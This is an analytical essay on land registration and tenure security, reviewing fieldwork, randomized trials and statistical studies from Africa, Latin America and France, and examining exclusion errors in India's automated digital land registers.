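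The government later sent surveyors into some of the places they had avoided. Before the 2013 election, the prime minister recruited 5,000 student volunteers, put them in military uniforms and sent them to remote provinces to measure poor people's land. *Struggling against excuses winning back land in Cambodia* reports that in one area set aside for plantations, officials surveyed smallholders' plots and later cancelled the results.

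Organizations still measure tenure security by titles. *Decentering emergent truths on tenure security* (German and Braga, 2019) quotes a World Bank web page that calls secure property rights "a rare luxury" and supports this with the share of people who hold a registered title. By that measure, the farmers in Biddulph's village became secure when they received their titles.

### How registers go out of date

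In the early 1970s Coldham compared the register with what had happened in East Kadianga, a Luo area in western Kenya, and Gathinja, a Kikuyu area in Central Province. His interpreters were local and could tell him which registered owners had died. Haugerud and Mwangi cite a World Bank study of the first five years of Rwanda's digital titling program.

| Place | Type of change | Registered | Unregistered |
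|---|---|---|---|
| East Kadianga | Sales | 29 | At least 13 |
| East Kadianga | Inheritances | 1 | At least 28 |
| Gathinja | Sales of whole plots | 11 | At least 2 |
| Gathinja | Inheritances | 9 | At least 33 |
| Rural Rwanda | All land transactions | 13% | 87% |

The Kenyan numbers are small, but the difference between sales and inheritances is large. At most 3.4 percent of inheritances were registered in East Kadianga, and at most 21.4 percent in Gathinja, one of the country's more prosperous and better-educated areas. The problem was already familiar in 1963, when a government officer wrote that more than 3,000 titles in Kiambu district were still in the names of dead people after about four years of full registration.

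Most people who failed to register a change did not see why they should. Others had specific reasons. For example, some fathers held that the land became their sons' only when the fathers died, and some buyers and sellers expected the land control board to refuse consent. Family quarrels did not keep inheritances off the register. Coldham examined the 88 succession cases that one magistrate's court decided in 1973 and found that none was contested. The families had already agreed, and the magistrate recorded their decisions.

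The state's attempt to pay for better information also went wrong. Some local registrars of deaths were private individuals, who were paid fifty cents for each death they reported. A few reported deaths that had not happened, while most real deaths went unreported. Even accurate reports did not reach the land registrar, because the two offices did not share information.

Rwanda made first registration cheap and nearly universal, but its register still began to go out of date. Ali, Deininger and Duponchel (2016), in *Using administrative data to assess the impact and sustainability of Rwanda's land tenure regularization*, found that registered sales in 2014/15 were 5.6 percent of residential land in Kigali but only 0.1 percent of farmland in the rest of the country. Many farmers were selling or transferring land without registering the change, as the later study's figure of 87 percent shows,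 so the gap does not simply mean that farmers rarely sell. Many people in that study blamed fees they could not afford. Local offices and information campaigns reduced the problem but did not end it. Some owners did find the register useful, since they had secured $2.6 billion in mortgages against land and buildings.

An out-of-date entry harms some people more than others. If a father divides his farm among his sons and registers nothing, a buyer can still rely on the register, because the father remains the legal owner. The sons have no title, and their father could evict them. The anthropologist Parker Shipton, whom Haugerud and Mwangi quote, wrote that making tenure more secure for one person "usually means lowering it for someone else", especially the titleholder's close relatives.

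Haugerud and Mwangi followed one such case in Embu for more than twenty years. A woman they call Muthoni left her husband in the 1980s, and her father, an influential elder, promised her more than ten acres. He helped her start a farm there, and she planted coffee, a permanent crop that local people treat as a sign of a lasting claim. Her father died before dividing his land. A court then put a kinsman, Nyaga, in charge of dividing it and issuing the titles, and Muthoni says he promised to honour her father's wishes.

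In 1997 she still trusted Nyaga to do it, but in 2020 he was still the registered owner. By then his family was talking of giving her and her sons a smaller share, and younger men in the wider family were pressing for larger inheritances. Land in the area had become crowded and expensive. Nyaga spoke of her with sympathy, and nobody had forged a document or driven her off. But as long as the title stayed in his name, her future on the farm depended on what he decided.

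### Power without a register

Muthoni might have had similar trouble in a village with no register, because custom also made women's access to land in Embu depend on the goodwill of male relatives. Valkonen's *Examining sources of land tenure (in)security* reviews research from several regions and concludes that the local relationships people rely on to protect their land often favour the powerful over women and the young.

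Some rulers preferred not to register land. Boone writes that colonial governments in much of Africa chose not to record individual holdings, partly because they wanted chiefs to keep control over who got land. Later governments settled farmers in Kenya's Rift Valley without giving them titles, which kept the settlers dependent on the politicians who had let them in. In Cambodia in the early 1980s, long before mass titling, local officials took the best land for themselves and distributed the rest.

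Registration also transferred land to people who had less of it. In Nyanza, Coldham found that a customary tenant who had farmed a plot for long enough could become its absolute owner, which ended the rights of the man who had let him farm it. Fathers with grown sons very rarely registered everything in their own names, and one divided his land among fourteen sons. Women gained much less. They held 6 percent of the registered plots in East Koguta, mostly as widows with young families.

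Coldham also thought titles did little to weaken the clan elders, who were already losing control of land sales. In the two areas where he studied sales, he found only one person who had consulted the elders.

The case of the Kikuyu guardians shows most clearly what registration added. Custom already gave a guardian control of the land and a duty to share it out. When he registered himself as owner, the register recorded his control but not his duty. His relatives could still argue with him, but he now held a document that courts and buyers would accept, and he could sell to a stranger who had never heard of the duty. Nyaga's title gave him a similar advantage over Muthoni, whether or not he meant to use it.

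### How researchers chose their villages

These studies explain how people lose land but give little idea of how often it happens. Coldham relied on a few places and warned that many of his informants were biased. Haugerud and Mwangi draw on a study that began with 82 farm families in one fertile county, and Muthoni's story comes from one of the two extended families they describe in detail. The Inspection Panel went to Boeung Kak because people there had complained, so its report was bound to describe a place where something had gone wrong.

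None of these researchers compared a registered village with a similar one that had no register. Land in Embu was becoming scarcer and more expensive while Muthoni waited, so fieldwork there cannot separate the effect of the title from that of the price.

The favourable evidence from Cambodia has its own selection problem. Surveys repeatedly found that a large majority of respondents were satisfied with the titling project, but these respondents had all received titles, so the surveys could not have included the families the project left out at Boeung Kak.

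## What trials and statistical studies of titling measured

Economists have compared places that had a registration program with similar places that did not, a comparison missing from the fieldwork. The most reliable method is a *randomized trial*, in which a lottery decides who gets the program, so the two groups initially differ only by chance. Without a lottery, researchers look for a *natural experiment*, in which an accident of law or geography gave the program to some people but not to similar others. Their results are generally more favourable to registration than those of the fieldwork, but most of the gains are modest, and they depend on whom the researchers interviewed.

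### Boundary stones in Benin

Benin had the first large randomized trial of land formalization. From 2006 to 2011, the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, paid for a rural program known by its French initials, PFR. Villages had to apply, and public lotteries chose 300 of the 576 that qualified. In those 300, a local committee and a team of surveyors mapped the farmland, settled disputes in front of the neighbours and marked the boundaries with cornerstones. They completed this work in 283 villages, and six villages refused to cooperate. Certificates were to be issued later.

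*Formalizing Rural Land Rights in West Africa* (Goldstein, Houngbedji and colleagues, 2015) reports data from 291 of the qualifying villages, collected in March and April 2011. Land surveyors had finished work an average of 11 months earlier, and nobody yet had a certificate. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of boundary stones, an agreed map and the expectation of a certificate.

| Outcome | Villages that lost the lottery | Difference in program villages |
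|---|---|---|
| Parcels with clear borders | 6.1% | +27 points |
| Parcels where someone planted trees in the past year | 4.0% | +1.7 points |
| Parcels growing perennial cash crops, such as cashew or oil palm | 6.7% | +2.6 points |
| Household heads who say they can sell the parcel | 55.4% | +4 points (marginal) |
| Parcels let or sharecropped out | 6.5% | −1.6 points (marginal) |
| Parcels with a land conflict in the past year | 5.2% | None detected |
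| Parcels whose holders fear losing them during fallow | 11.6% | None detected |

If the program had no effect, differences as large as the two marked "marginal" would still occur by chance up to 10 percent of the time. The rise in perennial crops is small in percentage points but equals 39 percent of the starting level. The later journal article, *Formalization without certification?*, reports an overall shift towards long-term investment of 23 to 43 percent.

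Goldstein and colleagues explain the shift with a model in which a farmer divides labour between a crop that ripens within the season and one that takes years. The chance that someone takes the land before the harvest grows with the wait. In an invented example, a farmer has a 10 percent chance of losing a field in any year. He has a 90 percent chance of still holding it after one year, when he can sell his beans, but only a 59 percent chance after five, when his cashew trees begin to bear. If cornerstones halve the annual risk, those chances rise to 95 and 77 percent. The expected return rises by about 6 percent on beans and 31 percent on cashew, so the farmer has reason to move labour into trees.

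The survey found no increase in yields, but cashew and oil palm take at least four to five years to bear fruit. It also found no decrease in the fear of losing land, which is harder to reconcile with the model, in which greater security leads farmers to plant. Goldstein and colleagues note that such fears are difficult to measure. They add that people in some places treat a planted tree as equivalent to ownership, and that custom usually discourages people with secondary rights from planting trees. Some of the new trees may therefore have helped people claim land. If the household head on parcel 417 planted cashew on the lower half, a survey would record an investment, even though the tenant would have lost his plot and the herders their stubble.

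The decline in letting raises a similar doubt. Owners may have taken back land from tenants to reassert their rights before the certificates arrived, or they may have put off new agreements. Households in program villages rented in about as much land as those elsewhere, which suggests that few tenants lost land. But the analysis excluded the 15 percent of surveyed households that had no parcel in their own village, so it would have missed a tenant who had just lost his only field. The program was meant to record secondary rights, but staff concentrated on owners.

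Women who headed households were 23 percentage points less likely than men to have attended a meeting about the program, but they still responded to it. They left more land fallow, an increase of 1.5 percentage points from near zero. Fallowing restores the soil but can lead relatives to treat the field as vacant. Yields on their parcels inside the program villages fell by about 35 percent, and they used more fertilizer and improved seed on fields outside the village, where surveyors had not marked boundaries with stones. Goldstein and colleagues infer that these women were guarding their less secure land by working it. Their parcels inside the villages were also smaller than those in the comparison villages, which guarding alone would not explain. These results are less certain than the overall averages because the group had only 907 parcels.

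### Widows who stayed

Botea, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) returned to the same households in 2015 for *Certified to Stay?* and checked which widows were still there. A widow in rural Benin has usually farmed her husband's family land. To keep it after his death, she may need to marry his younger brother or live with a son who inherits. In the villages that lost the lottery, 80.5 percent of households headed by a widow in 2011 were still in the village four years later. In program villages, the figure was about 12 percentage points higher.

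The program mainly helped widows without a son at home, who became 21 percentage points more likely to stay. The study detected no effect on widows who lived with a son. In villages without the program, widows with a son at home were 17 points more likely to stay than those without one, so the program protected a widow about as much as a son did. This is the best experimental evidence that formalization can help people who have little protection under custom.

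Botea and colleagues also report that women widowed after the program were 23 percent more likely to stay in their village, but this result is weaker than the paper's introduction and conclusion suggest. The figure is based on the share of households with a married couple in 2011 that were headed by a widow in the same village by 2015. That share was 5.3 percent in comparison villages and 1.2 percentage points higher in program villages, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among couples without a son at home, the difference was 5.4 percentage points and statistically significant.

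It is also uncertain whether the written record protected the widows. By March 2015 officials had delivered 14,558 certificates, fewer than a quarter of those expected, but the program had also set up elected land committees. The program raised the chance that a village's main land institution had a female member by 44.5 percentage points, from 8 percent. A village could enter the lottery only if it supported women's and girls' right to inherit land, so the sample leaves out the places where opposition was strongest.

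Opinions changed less than the widows' results might suggest. Wives in program villages were 5 percentage points less likely to expect to inherit nothing, but mostly because more of them answered "don't know". Men there were 12 points more likely to believe that the program made women's tenure safer, but no more likely to believe this about tenants or migrants.

### Wives with and without a certificate in Rwanda

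Before its national campaign, Rwanda tested registration in four small administrative areas called cells, where staff recorded 14,908 parcels in 2007 and 2008. The government did not assign registration by lottery, so Ali, Deininger and Goldstein (2011), in *Environmental and Gender Impacts of Land Tenure Regularization in Africa*, compared households just inside the cell boundaries with households just outside, assuming that these neighbours had been alike before the pilot. They interviewed 3,554 households in 2010, about two and a half years after the pilot, and based their results on the three rural cells.

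Households in the pilot were almost 10 percentage points more likely to build or maintain terraces and other defences against erosion, about double the change in the comparison group. Among households headed by women, the increase was about 19 points. People were 9 points more likely to know who would inherit their land, and daughters benefited almost as much as sons. Land transactions became less common, so the pilot did not cause a wave of distress sales. However, a new flat fee, which could exceed a quarter of the value of a small plot, may have discouraged transfers.

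In Rwanda, the effect on a woman living with a partner depended on whether her marriage was registered. Wives with a marriage certificate became 17 percentage points more likely to count as joint owners, while women without one became 8 points less likely to have documented ownership. The law recognized only registered, monogamous marriages, not customary or polygamous unions. Some couples lived together informally because they could not afford a proper wedding.

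About 76 percent of couples had the certificate. Ali and colleagues reported results separately for women with and without it, which revealed a loss for the nearly one quarter without it. A single average for all these women would have shown only a gain of roughly 11 points.

### Titles and credit in cities

Squatters in cities often have more reason than farmers to fear eviction, so a title could matter more to them. Galiani and Schargrodsky (2010), in *Property Rights for the Poor*, studied a suburb of Buenos Aires where squatters had occupied private land in 1981. Three years later a law expropriated the owners to give the occupants title. Some owners accepted the state's compensation, while others fought over the amount in Argentina's slow courts. Whether a family got a title therefore depended on the decision of its plot's former owner, not on the family's wealth or persistence.

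Families with titles invested more in their houses, had smaller households and gave their children more education. Easier borrowing did not explain these gains. *The Deregularization of Land Titles*, a later article by Galiani and Schargrodsky, found that a large fraction of households that had gone through a death, a divorce or a sale no longer had formal title. Kenyan registers also went out of date when families did not record inheritances.

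Studies in the cities of Peru, de Soto's home country, found similar results. According to Ali and colleagues, a 2007 study by the economist Erica Field found that titles freed former squatters, especially women, from staying at home to guard their plots. They took outside jobs, their incomes rose and fewer children worked. In 2006 Field and Máximo Torero had found little of the improvement in credit that de Soto's theory predicts.

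A title makes a loan easier to get only if the owner wants to borrow and is short of credit, the property is worth enough to cover the debt, and the lender can sell it at reasonable cost after a default. A small house in a poor district may not meet the last two conditions even with a flawless title. Rwanda's $2.6 billion in mortgages shows that some owners meet all of them, but not that registration caused the lending.

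The most recent urban evidence comes from Kananga, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Balán (2026), in *Property Rights Provide an Exit From Social Institutions*, describes a campaign that he and three other researchers ran with the provincial government. Staff visited residents at home, measured their plots and assembled the paperwork. They kept the price at the official $100, though residents often paid $1,000 or more. The campaign raised the share of residents who began an application by 44 percentage points and the share who received a title by almost 14. Residents were less likely to complete the process where the local chief had political connections.

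Balán and his colleagues also measured the program's effect on community ties, which most evaluations ignore. Residents of Kananga spend about 11.5 percent of their monthly income on churches, weddings, funerals and unpaid communal labour. Households in the program took less part in mutual aid societies and savings clubs, gave less to churches and thought worse of their chiefs. Balán interprets this as greater freedom from costly obligations, which may well be right for those households. But mutual aid societies depend on their members' contributions, and his reported results do not cover the people who lost support when these households withdrew.

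The close ties among neighbours that help a tenant or widow keep an unwritten claim can also discourage outsiders from investing. In an experiment on land investment in rural Benin, Arruñada, Fabbri and colleagues (2025, *Insider Collusion as a Threat to Property Rights*) found that potential investors from the city put in less money when they saw a higher risk that villagers would collude to take their land.

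### Did a cadastre strengthen the French state?

Scott argues that property maps mainly served tax officials. Degrave (2024), in *The Limits of Informational Capacity*, tested this on the French cadastre, which Napoleon's government started in 1807 in order to distribute the land tax more fairly. State-appointed experts were to map and value every plot. After Napoleon fell, a royalist majority cut the funding, and an 1821 law left the valuation to local landowners. Surveyors did not finish until the 1840s. Degrave dated their arrival in 2,697 cantons (groups of neighbouring communes) and could therefore compare places that already had a cadastre with places that did not yet have one.

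The cadastre did little to increase the state's power to tax while surveying was under way. As surveyors covered more of a department, its land tax receipts, if anything, fell. Tax collectors became no more professional, and the state did not cut its spending on billeting soldiers with people who paid late. Degrave argues that landowners tolerated the survey on condition that their taxes stayed low and fixed, and that governments were moving towards indirect taxes anyway.

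By 1881, communes that the state's own experts had surveyed before 1821 were collecting about 3.5 percent more direct tax per person than nearby communes surveyed later under local control. This comparison is less secure, because the communes surveyed early tended to be closer to administrative capitals and on flatter ground. Degrave adjusts for those differences but cannot rule out others.

The map had clearer effects on land use. Cantons became more likely to start public works after a survey by state experts. Communes also appear to have privatized more of their common land, mostly by renting it out. The evidence for this comes from the archives of 28 departments. Its measure is rough, counting recorded changes in the status of common land but not the villagers who had grazed animals there. This evidence gives some support to Scott's claim that maps help to remake tenure, even in a country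 where the cadastral map had no legal force. There is less support for his claim that maps strengthen the state, since landowners could limit what officials did with the information.

### Reviews of the evidence

In 2014, Steven Lawry and colleagues published the first major synthesis, a review of 20 quantitative studies for the Campbell Collaboration, a research network that publishes systematic reviews. They found large gains in farm productivity in Latin America and Asia but much smaller gains in Africa. They suggested that customary tenure already gave many African farmers reasonable security, and that poorer farmers with less public investment around them had fewer ways to use a title. They found no good evidence that the gains came from better access to credit.

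By 2018 economists had published more than a hundred quantitative studies of rural land programs. About two-thirds reported benefits for people or the environment, but fewer than half combined a proper comparison group with data from more than one date. The two-thirds figure also counts a gain in tree planting the same as a gain in income.

*Land tenure formalization and regularization activities in low-income countries*, a 2022 assessment by the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), applied stricter conditions for including studies. It kept 14 evaluations of six programs in five African countries. Investment rose in Benin, Ethiopia and Rwanda, but certification raised productivity only in Ethiopia. 3ie suggests that Ethiopia's farmers may have gained more because customary systems there had almost disappeared and their land was particularly insecure. This fits Lawry and colleagues'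 explanation for Africa's weaker results, and what Biddulph saw in Cambodian villages where titles changed little because people already felt safe.

A land registration program's effect on a woman generally depends on which rule it uses to recognize her claim and who sits on the committee that applies the rule. According to 3ie, every evaluation that examined gender found that the programs widened the gap between women and men, but that is too sweeping. In Rwanda most wives gained documented rights, and in Benin women caught up with men on fallowing while falling behind on yields. Later results for Benin's widows also count against 3ie's claim.

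All 14 evaluations measured effects within four years of the program. That is long enough to detect new terraces or newly planted trees, but many of the losses in the Kenyan fieldwork came when an owner died, sold land or divided it among his children.

### Whom the surveys could find

Fieldworkers often reported worse outcomes partly because they, or the people who called them in, went where there was trouble. Surveys can err in the opposite direction. Suppose an evaluator draws names from the register to learn whether registration helped the users of parcel 417. She finds the household head and, if she visits him at home, his wife, but she will not find the tenant or the herders however many names she draws, because they aren't in the register.

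Suppose 100 households used a village's land before registration. Eighty of them gain $10 each, and the other 20, whose claims the register omits, lose $30 each. The average is a gain of $2, but a survey of registered holders would show a gain of $10. In general, if a share *d* of the original users lose an amount *l* each and the rest gain *g* each, a survey that covers only the gainers overstates the average by *d*(*g* + *l*). If each loser in the example lost more than $40, the program would do harm on average, but the survey would still show a $10 gain. Surveying more registered holders would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

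Choosing villages by lottery does not fix this problem. If the 20 households leave, a survey of everyone still in the village also shows a gain of $10. To find the true figure, researchers need a list of land users from before the program and must track those who leave.

| Study | Where the sample came from | Who could be missing | Time after the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benin, 2011 survey | Village household lists, drawn up after most boundary work | People who had left; households with no parcel in their village | 11 months on average |
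| Benin, 2015 follow-up | The households surveyed in 2011 | People who left before the 2011 survey | About four years |
| Rwanda pilot | Inside the cells, the program's parcel maps; outside, houses on satellite images | In the pilot cells, people without a parcel on the map | About two and a half years |
| French cadastre | Departments, cantons and communes | Individual land users, whom the data do not follow | Up to 1881 for taxes |

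The Rwandan study is the most exposed to this problem because researchers sampled the pilot area from parcels the program had mapped, whereas a family that had lost its land could enter the comparison group if it had a roof visible from space. Ali and colleagues found the two groups alike on most fixed characteristics, which limits the worry, but households in the pilot had held their parcels for longer. They link this to the decline in land deals, but it would also arise if the sample had missed recent arrivals with weaker claims. A survey of couples also could not include a woman whose partner had already sent her away.

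The Benin trial avoids the worst of the problem because its researchers drew households from village lists, not from the land record. But Goldstein and colleagues had no data on migration during the program, and they acknowledge that their sample would be inadequate if the program had changed who left. They did find that equal shares of households were farming in villages with and without the program.

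The follow-up comes closest to avoiding the fault, since it treats leaving as an outcome instead of dropping the people who leave. Of the 3,507 households in the 2011 survey, 231 had moved by 2015. Researchers found and interviewed only 32 of these, so they know that the others moved but not how they fared. They also counted a household as present if they could find any member of it, so a widow could have left a household that still counted as present because a relative stayed.

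The first interviews came too late to include any widow whose in-laws drove her out while the committee was settling boundaries, between 2009 and early 2011. If that happened often, the widows left in program villages would have been those with the strongest positions, and more of them would have stayed anyway. But in the 2011 sample, women headed 17 percent of households in program villages and 16 percent elsewhere, so there is no sign that large numbers had been driven out.

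Two urban studies avoid parts of the problem in other ways. The Kananga study measured the campaign's effects on all the households assigned to it, including the many that never received a title. The later work in Buenos Aires examined what happened to titled families after a death, divorce or sale. Neither study covers people whose claims nobody had recorded. The household surveys in Benin and Rwanda also could not sample herders who arrive after the harvest and move on.

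The choice of outcomes also makes titling look better, because evaluators mostly measure what landholders do with their parcels, such as planting or building. They can still learn about harm by asking about it, as the independent review in Cambodia did when it found that titling had hurt about a fifth of households.

Even a survey that reached everyone could miss problems that emerged later. An evaluator visiting Muthoni's farm in Embu in 1997 would have found a perennial crop and a farmer who expected to keep her land. This would have looked like success on the measures used in Benin, but by 2020 her claim was in doubt.

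## Digital land registers that decide automatically

Governments increasingly connect land registers to software that releases payments, allocates fertilizer or blocks a sale, often before any official has looked at the case. A mistake in a paper register usually harmed someone only when a relative, buyer or court relied on it, but in a connected register the same mistake can cost someone money every season. The software may refuse a person who is entitled (an *exclusion error*) or accept one who is not (an *inclusion error*).

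Most of this software is simple. A *database rule* applies a fixed condition, such as paying only people who have an entry in the register. A *matching algorithm* compares two records and estimates whether they refer to the same person. *Machine learning*, in which a program derives its own criteria from examples, plays a much smaller part. The failures of these systems are therefore evidence about what happens when software acts automatically on a register, and only indirectly about AI.

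### How India builds a Farmer ID

India's AgriStack consists of three databases that the states maintain: village maps, a record of the crop on each plot, and a registry of farmers. Everyone in the registry gets a Farmer ID. *The building blocks of AgriStack*, by the consultancy MicroSave, describes how states create these IDs from their digital land records and from Aadhaar, the national identity number linked to each holder's biometric data, such as fingerprints.

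| Step | What happens | Kind of decision |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping | Software gathers the plots in a village that seem to have the same owner, using welfare and insurance databases that contain Aadhaar numbers | Matching algorithm |
| Claiming | A farmer claims a group of plots online, with help or at a government camp | Human |
| Scoring | Software rates how well the names match, from 0 to 100 | Matching algorithm |
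| Approval | A score of 80 or more can pass automatically, 31 to 79 goes to an official, and 30 or less needs correction first | Database rule, with an official for the middle scores |
| Updating | A sale or inheritance in the land record changes the farmer registry too | Database rule |

None of these steps needs machine learning, though the government does use AI elsewhere in farming. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Indian Agriculture* (2026), from the government's Press Information Bureau (PIB), describes a pest surveillance system that covers 66 crops, but that system advises on insects and does not decide who counts as a farmer.

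A perfect score means that the claimant's name matches the one in the land record, so if the record is wrong, the match repeats the error. The Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare's *Digital Identities to Farmers* (2026), an answer to questions in parliament, acknowledges that the registry's data in Maharashtra is as accurate as the land records it draws on. According to MicroSave, such records may be unreliable because heirs often fail to report a death, states write names in different formats, and revenue officers do not know who owns some plots.

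### What depends on the ID

India had created 116.4 million Farmer IDs by 30 November 2026, according to an official factsheet summarized in the news agency IANS's *India creates 11.64 crore farmer IDs ahead of target under AgriStack* (2026). It had 20.5 million in February 2025. Farmers use the ID to get subsidized credit, crop insurance and disaster relief, and to sell crops to the government at a guaranteed price. In Chhattisgarh, the state bought rice from more than 3.2 million farmers in one season through a system that relies on the IDs and the crop survey.

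The factsheet's best evidence of a benefit comes from Maharashtra. After crop losses in the 2025 monsoon season, the state paid more than 140 billion rupees to 8.9 million farmers within five days, or roughly 15,700 rupees each. Speed matters to a family that has lost a harvest and must buy seed for the next one. But the 8.9 million includes only people who were in the system, so it can't be used to estimate how many others lost crops.

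Tenants and sharecroppers are the largest group at risk of exclusion, because states build the registry from ownership records. When members of parliament asked about them in February 2025, the Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare replied in *Digital Agriculture Mission* (2025) that the software could register tenants and that each state could decide whether to include them. The ministry gave almost the same answer a year later. Any exclusion of tenants is therefore a matter of state policy rather than a limit of the schema.

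The registry includes women if they own land. Women held 19.3 million of the 76.3 million IDs, about a quarter, according to ministry figures for November 2025 cited in *Digital Agriculture Mission 2024*, by the policy institute IMPRI. A woman who farms land recorded in her husband's name does not qualify as its owner, however much of the work she does. On parcel 417, the household head would receive an ID, but his wife, his brother and the tenant would not.

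The Pioneer's *How Agri stack can catalyse reforms in land revenue administration*, an article by a former agriculture secretary, argues that the registry could help tenants. Indian landowners often refuse to record a tenancy because they fear the tenant will later claim the land. The Farmer ID confers no ownership, so an owner might be more willing to authorize a sharecropper to buy fertilizer or insure a crop using the ID. The article also reports that officials now face pressure to record inheritances promptly, because heirs need an ID to receive benefits. In Bihar, Jharkhand, Odisha and Assam, where much land is still in the names of ancestors, heirs can use an inheritance certificate until officials update the land record.

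That pressure addresses the problem Coldham found in Kenya, where families saw little reason to report a death. Linking the register to payments gives families a reason, but it also makes each remaining error more expensive for the family concerned. The argument about sharecroppers depends on the owner's consent, which a tenant in a dispute is unlikely to get.

### Four brothers, one name

*When Adivasi Farmers Come Face to Face with AgriStack* (The India Forum, 2026) describes an error that arose before AgriStack reached the village. Four brothers in the Alluri Sitaramaraju district of Andhra Pradesh, members of India's indigenous Adivasi communities, held a joint title to forest land under the Forest Rights Act of 2006. Each brother farmed his own portion, and the paper document listed all four names. When officials digitized the records, they entered the title under only one name.

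The other three brothers kept farming. Nobody had sold the land, and no court had cancelled their rights, as Kenyan courts did for the Esiroyo sons. But AgriStack takes its list of farmers from the digital record, where the three had no entry, so they could not create an ID. They could lose farm payments and formal credit, and they would lose more if the government made the ID compulsory for more programs.

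The schema was not at fault here either, since AgriStack can record each person's share in a plot and so could represent all four co-owners. Somebody dropped three names while copying the title, and the later software treated the copy as complete. The name-matching step could not catch this mistake because the brother still listed would match the record perfectly, and the other three would have no record to compare with their names.

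### Who is the cultivator?

Andhra Pradesh's older land records separated ownership from use. A village register called the *adangal* had a column for the person who cultivated each plot, whether owner or tenant. The News Minute's *In Andhra Pradesh, software flaws aid land grab* reports a claim by an activist, P. S. Ajay, that the state's digital portal, launched in 2015, automatically fills this column with the owner's name. Ajay says revenue officials explained the mechanism to him. If he is right, the portal replaced observations of who farmed each plot with an assumption that the owner did.

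A local revenue official told the same reporter that the government had dropped some columns because it had no use for so much detail. Scott describes the same reasoning among the officials who simplified paper maps. The state later issued cultivators separate cards, valid for eleven months, which restored part of the missing information but not the permanent column.

The report cites a 2022 survey by the group Rythu Swarajya Vedika of nearly 4,000 tenant farmers in nine districts. More than 90 percent had severe crop losses in at least one of the previous three years, but only 1 percent received disaster compensation. Only 3 percent of landless tenants were receiving a state farm payment they could qualify for. The survey shows that many tenants went without help, but not that the portal was the cause, because tenants may have fared just as badly under the paper records or may have lacked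 an owner's consent.

Some of the disputed changes in Andhra Pradesh involved people more than software. In the village of Gadabapalam, farmers from the Gadaba tribe found that the portal listed an Indian living abroad as the owner and cultivator of 23.4 acres. According to a village officer's report, eight farmers had agreed to give up the land for money. The farmers allege that the report is false and that the required officials never signed it. If so, the case resembles elite capture on a paper register. The villagers also had no computer, so they had to file freedom-of-information requests to see the documents behind the change.

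In another village, Chatterjeepuram, farmers downloaded their records in April 2025 and found that their names were missing. They could tell that the records had changed only because they had kept a printout from 2016. The portal logs changes, but according to the researcher Chakradhar Buddha, only a senior local official can view the log. Buddha also co-wrote the article about the four brothers, so the two accounts are not wholly independent.

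### Fertilizer by land record

Madhya Pradesh uses the Farmer ID to decide who can buy subsidized fertilizer and when. It tested its e-Vikas portal in three districts in October 2025 and extended it statewide on 1 April 2026. Free Press Journal's *MP Farmers To Receive Fertiliser Based On Land & Crop Requirements* (2026) describes the procedure. A farmer enters an ID and a one-time password, the portal calculates an amount from the recorded land and crop, and the farmer gets an electronic token that expires after 72 hours. Database rules govern every step except confirming who is applying.

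The state had to deal with demand for fertilizer that peaks at sowing time, when shortages and long queues tend to hurt small farmers most. Nishant Warwade, the state's agriculture secretary, told The Economic Times that 1.3 million farmers had used the system by 4 May and that long queues had virtually disappeared (*e-Vikas is driving behavioural shift towards need-based fertiliser use among farmers*). The agriculture department had invited the reporter to the state.

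Warwade also said that people whose land or ID is missing, including tenants, can apply through the portal, and that a revenue officer checks the claim, usually within 24 hours. For the tenant on parcel 417, this route would matter more than the accuracy of the register, if it worked at sowing time. The secretary said there was "absolutely no restriction" on purchases, since farmers could apply again, but Free Press Journal reports a limit of 50 bags a month, whatever the size of the farm.

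Fewer than 5 percent of farmers had asked for more fertilizer, which Warwade took as a sign that they accepted the recommended amounts. Some may also have found the first application slow or confusing and chosen not to submit another. The recommendation also depends on which crops are registered, and Agronom.info reports complaints that the system can undersupply farmers who grow unregistered crops such as fodder.

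By late July, farmers were protesting over the state's purchases of moong, a type of bean. As a further concession, ministers suspended the fertilizer tokens on 29 July and appointed a committee to review the system, as Free Press Journal's *MP Govt Raises Moong Procurement To 60% After Farmers’ Protest* (2026) reports. The portal was working again by October, before the wheat season.

Shagun (2026), in *Digitisation rush*, watched farmers use it that month at a service centre in Narmadapuram district. The operator opened four browser tabs at 9:55 a.m. and obtained the first token at 10:50. Ram Bharose Damle, who is 70 and farms one acre, had come five days in a row, for about two hours each day. He said the portal worked for about thirty minutes a day and the passwords often failed. When the portal finally offered him one 50-kilogram bag, the collection point was 35 to 40 kilometres away.

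A small purchase could take Damle several days even when the system identified him correctly. His difficulty did not come from an error in his land record. The Hindi newspaper Deshbandhu (2026) reports a similar complaint about server failures from Kamal Nath, an opposition politician and former chief minister who had an obvious interest in making it.

The national government is introducing a comparable system in stages. The Pioneer's *Govt expands digital fertiliser tracking system to link farmers* (2026) reports that trials matching fertilizer buyers with land records exposed gaps in the land and crop data. When a buyer appears in the sales records but not in the land records, the mismatch alone doesn't show whether the buyer is a fraud, a tenant or an heir.

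### Telangana's prohibited plots

Telangana launched its Dharani portal in October 2020 to handle land records and sales together. The chief minister, K. Chandrashekar Rao, promised that farmers would no longer have to go from office to office. Article 14's *As Telangana Industrialises, Names Of Hundreds Of Farmers Disappear* quotes him telling the state assembly in March 2021 that records could not "now be tampered with". Protecting records from tampering also makes honest corrections harder unless the designers provide a way to make them.

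Fifteen months after the launch, a committee of state ministers reviewed the complaints. Telangana Today's *Provision to correct errors on Dharani soon* (2022) gives the numbers:

| Problem | Scale |
|---|---|
| Plots wrongly on the list of land that people may not transfer | More than 100,000 applications, of which officials had dealt with 84,949 |
| Survey numbers or their subdivisions missing from the portal | About 34,666 complaints |
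| Wrong areas | More than 16,000 complaints |

A survey number identifies a piece of land, like a parcel number. An owner without one had nothing to select in the portal. A plot on the prohibited list appeared there, but a database rule blocked its owner from selling it. District officials also searched for errors themselves, examining about 6,327 villages and taking more than 181,000 subdivisions, covering 174,000 acres, off the prohibited list. They found errors that owners might never have complained about, perhaps because they had not yet tried to sell.

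The portal blocked some transactions that the law allowed. It accepted only one buyer and one seller, although several people could legally buy or sell land together. It also required the buyer's own fingerprint or other biometric data, so buyers could not send a representative, as the law permitted. The ministers recommended new modules for these cases and for several kinds of correction. Until programmers added them, a local official who agreed that a record was wrong might be unable to correct it in the portal.

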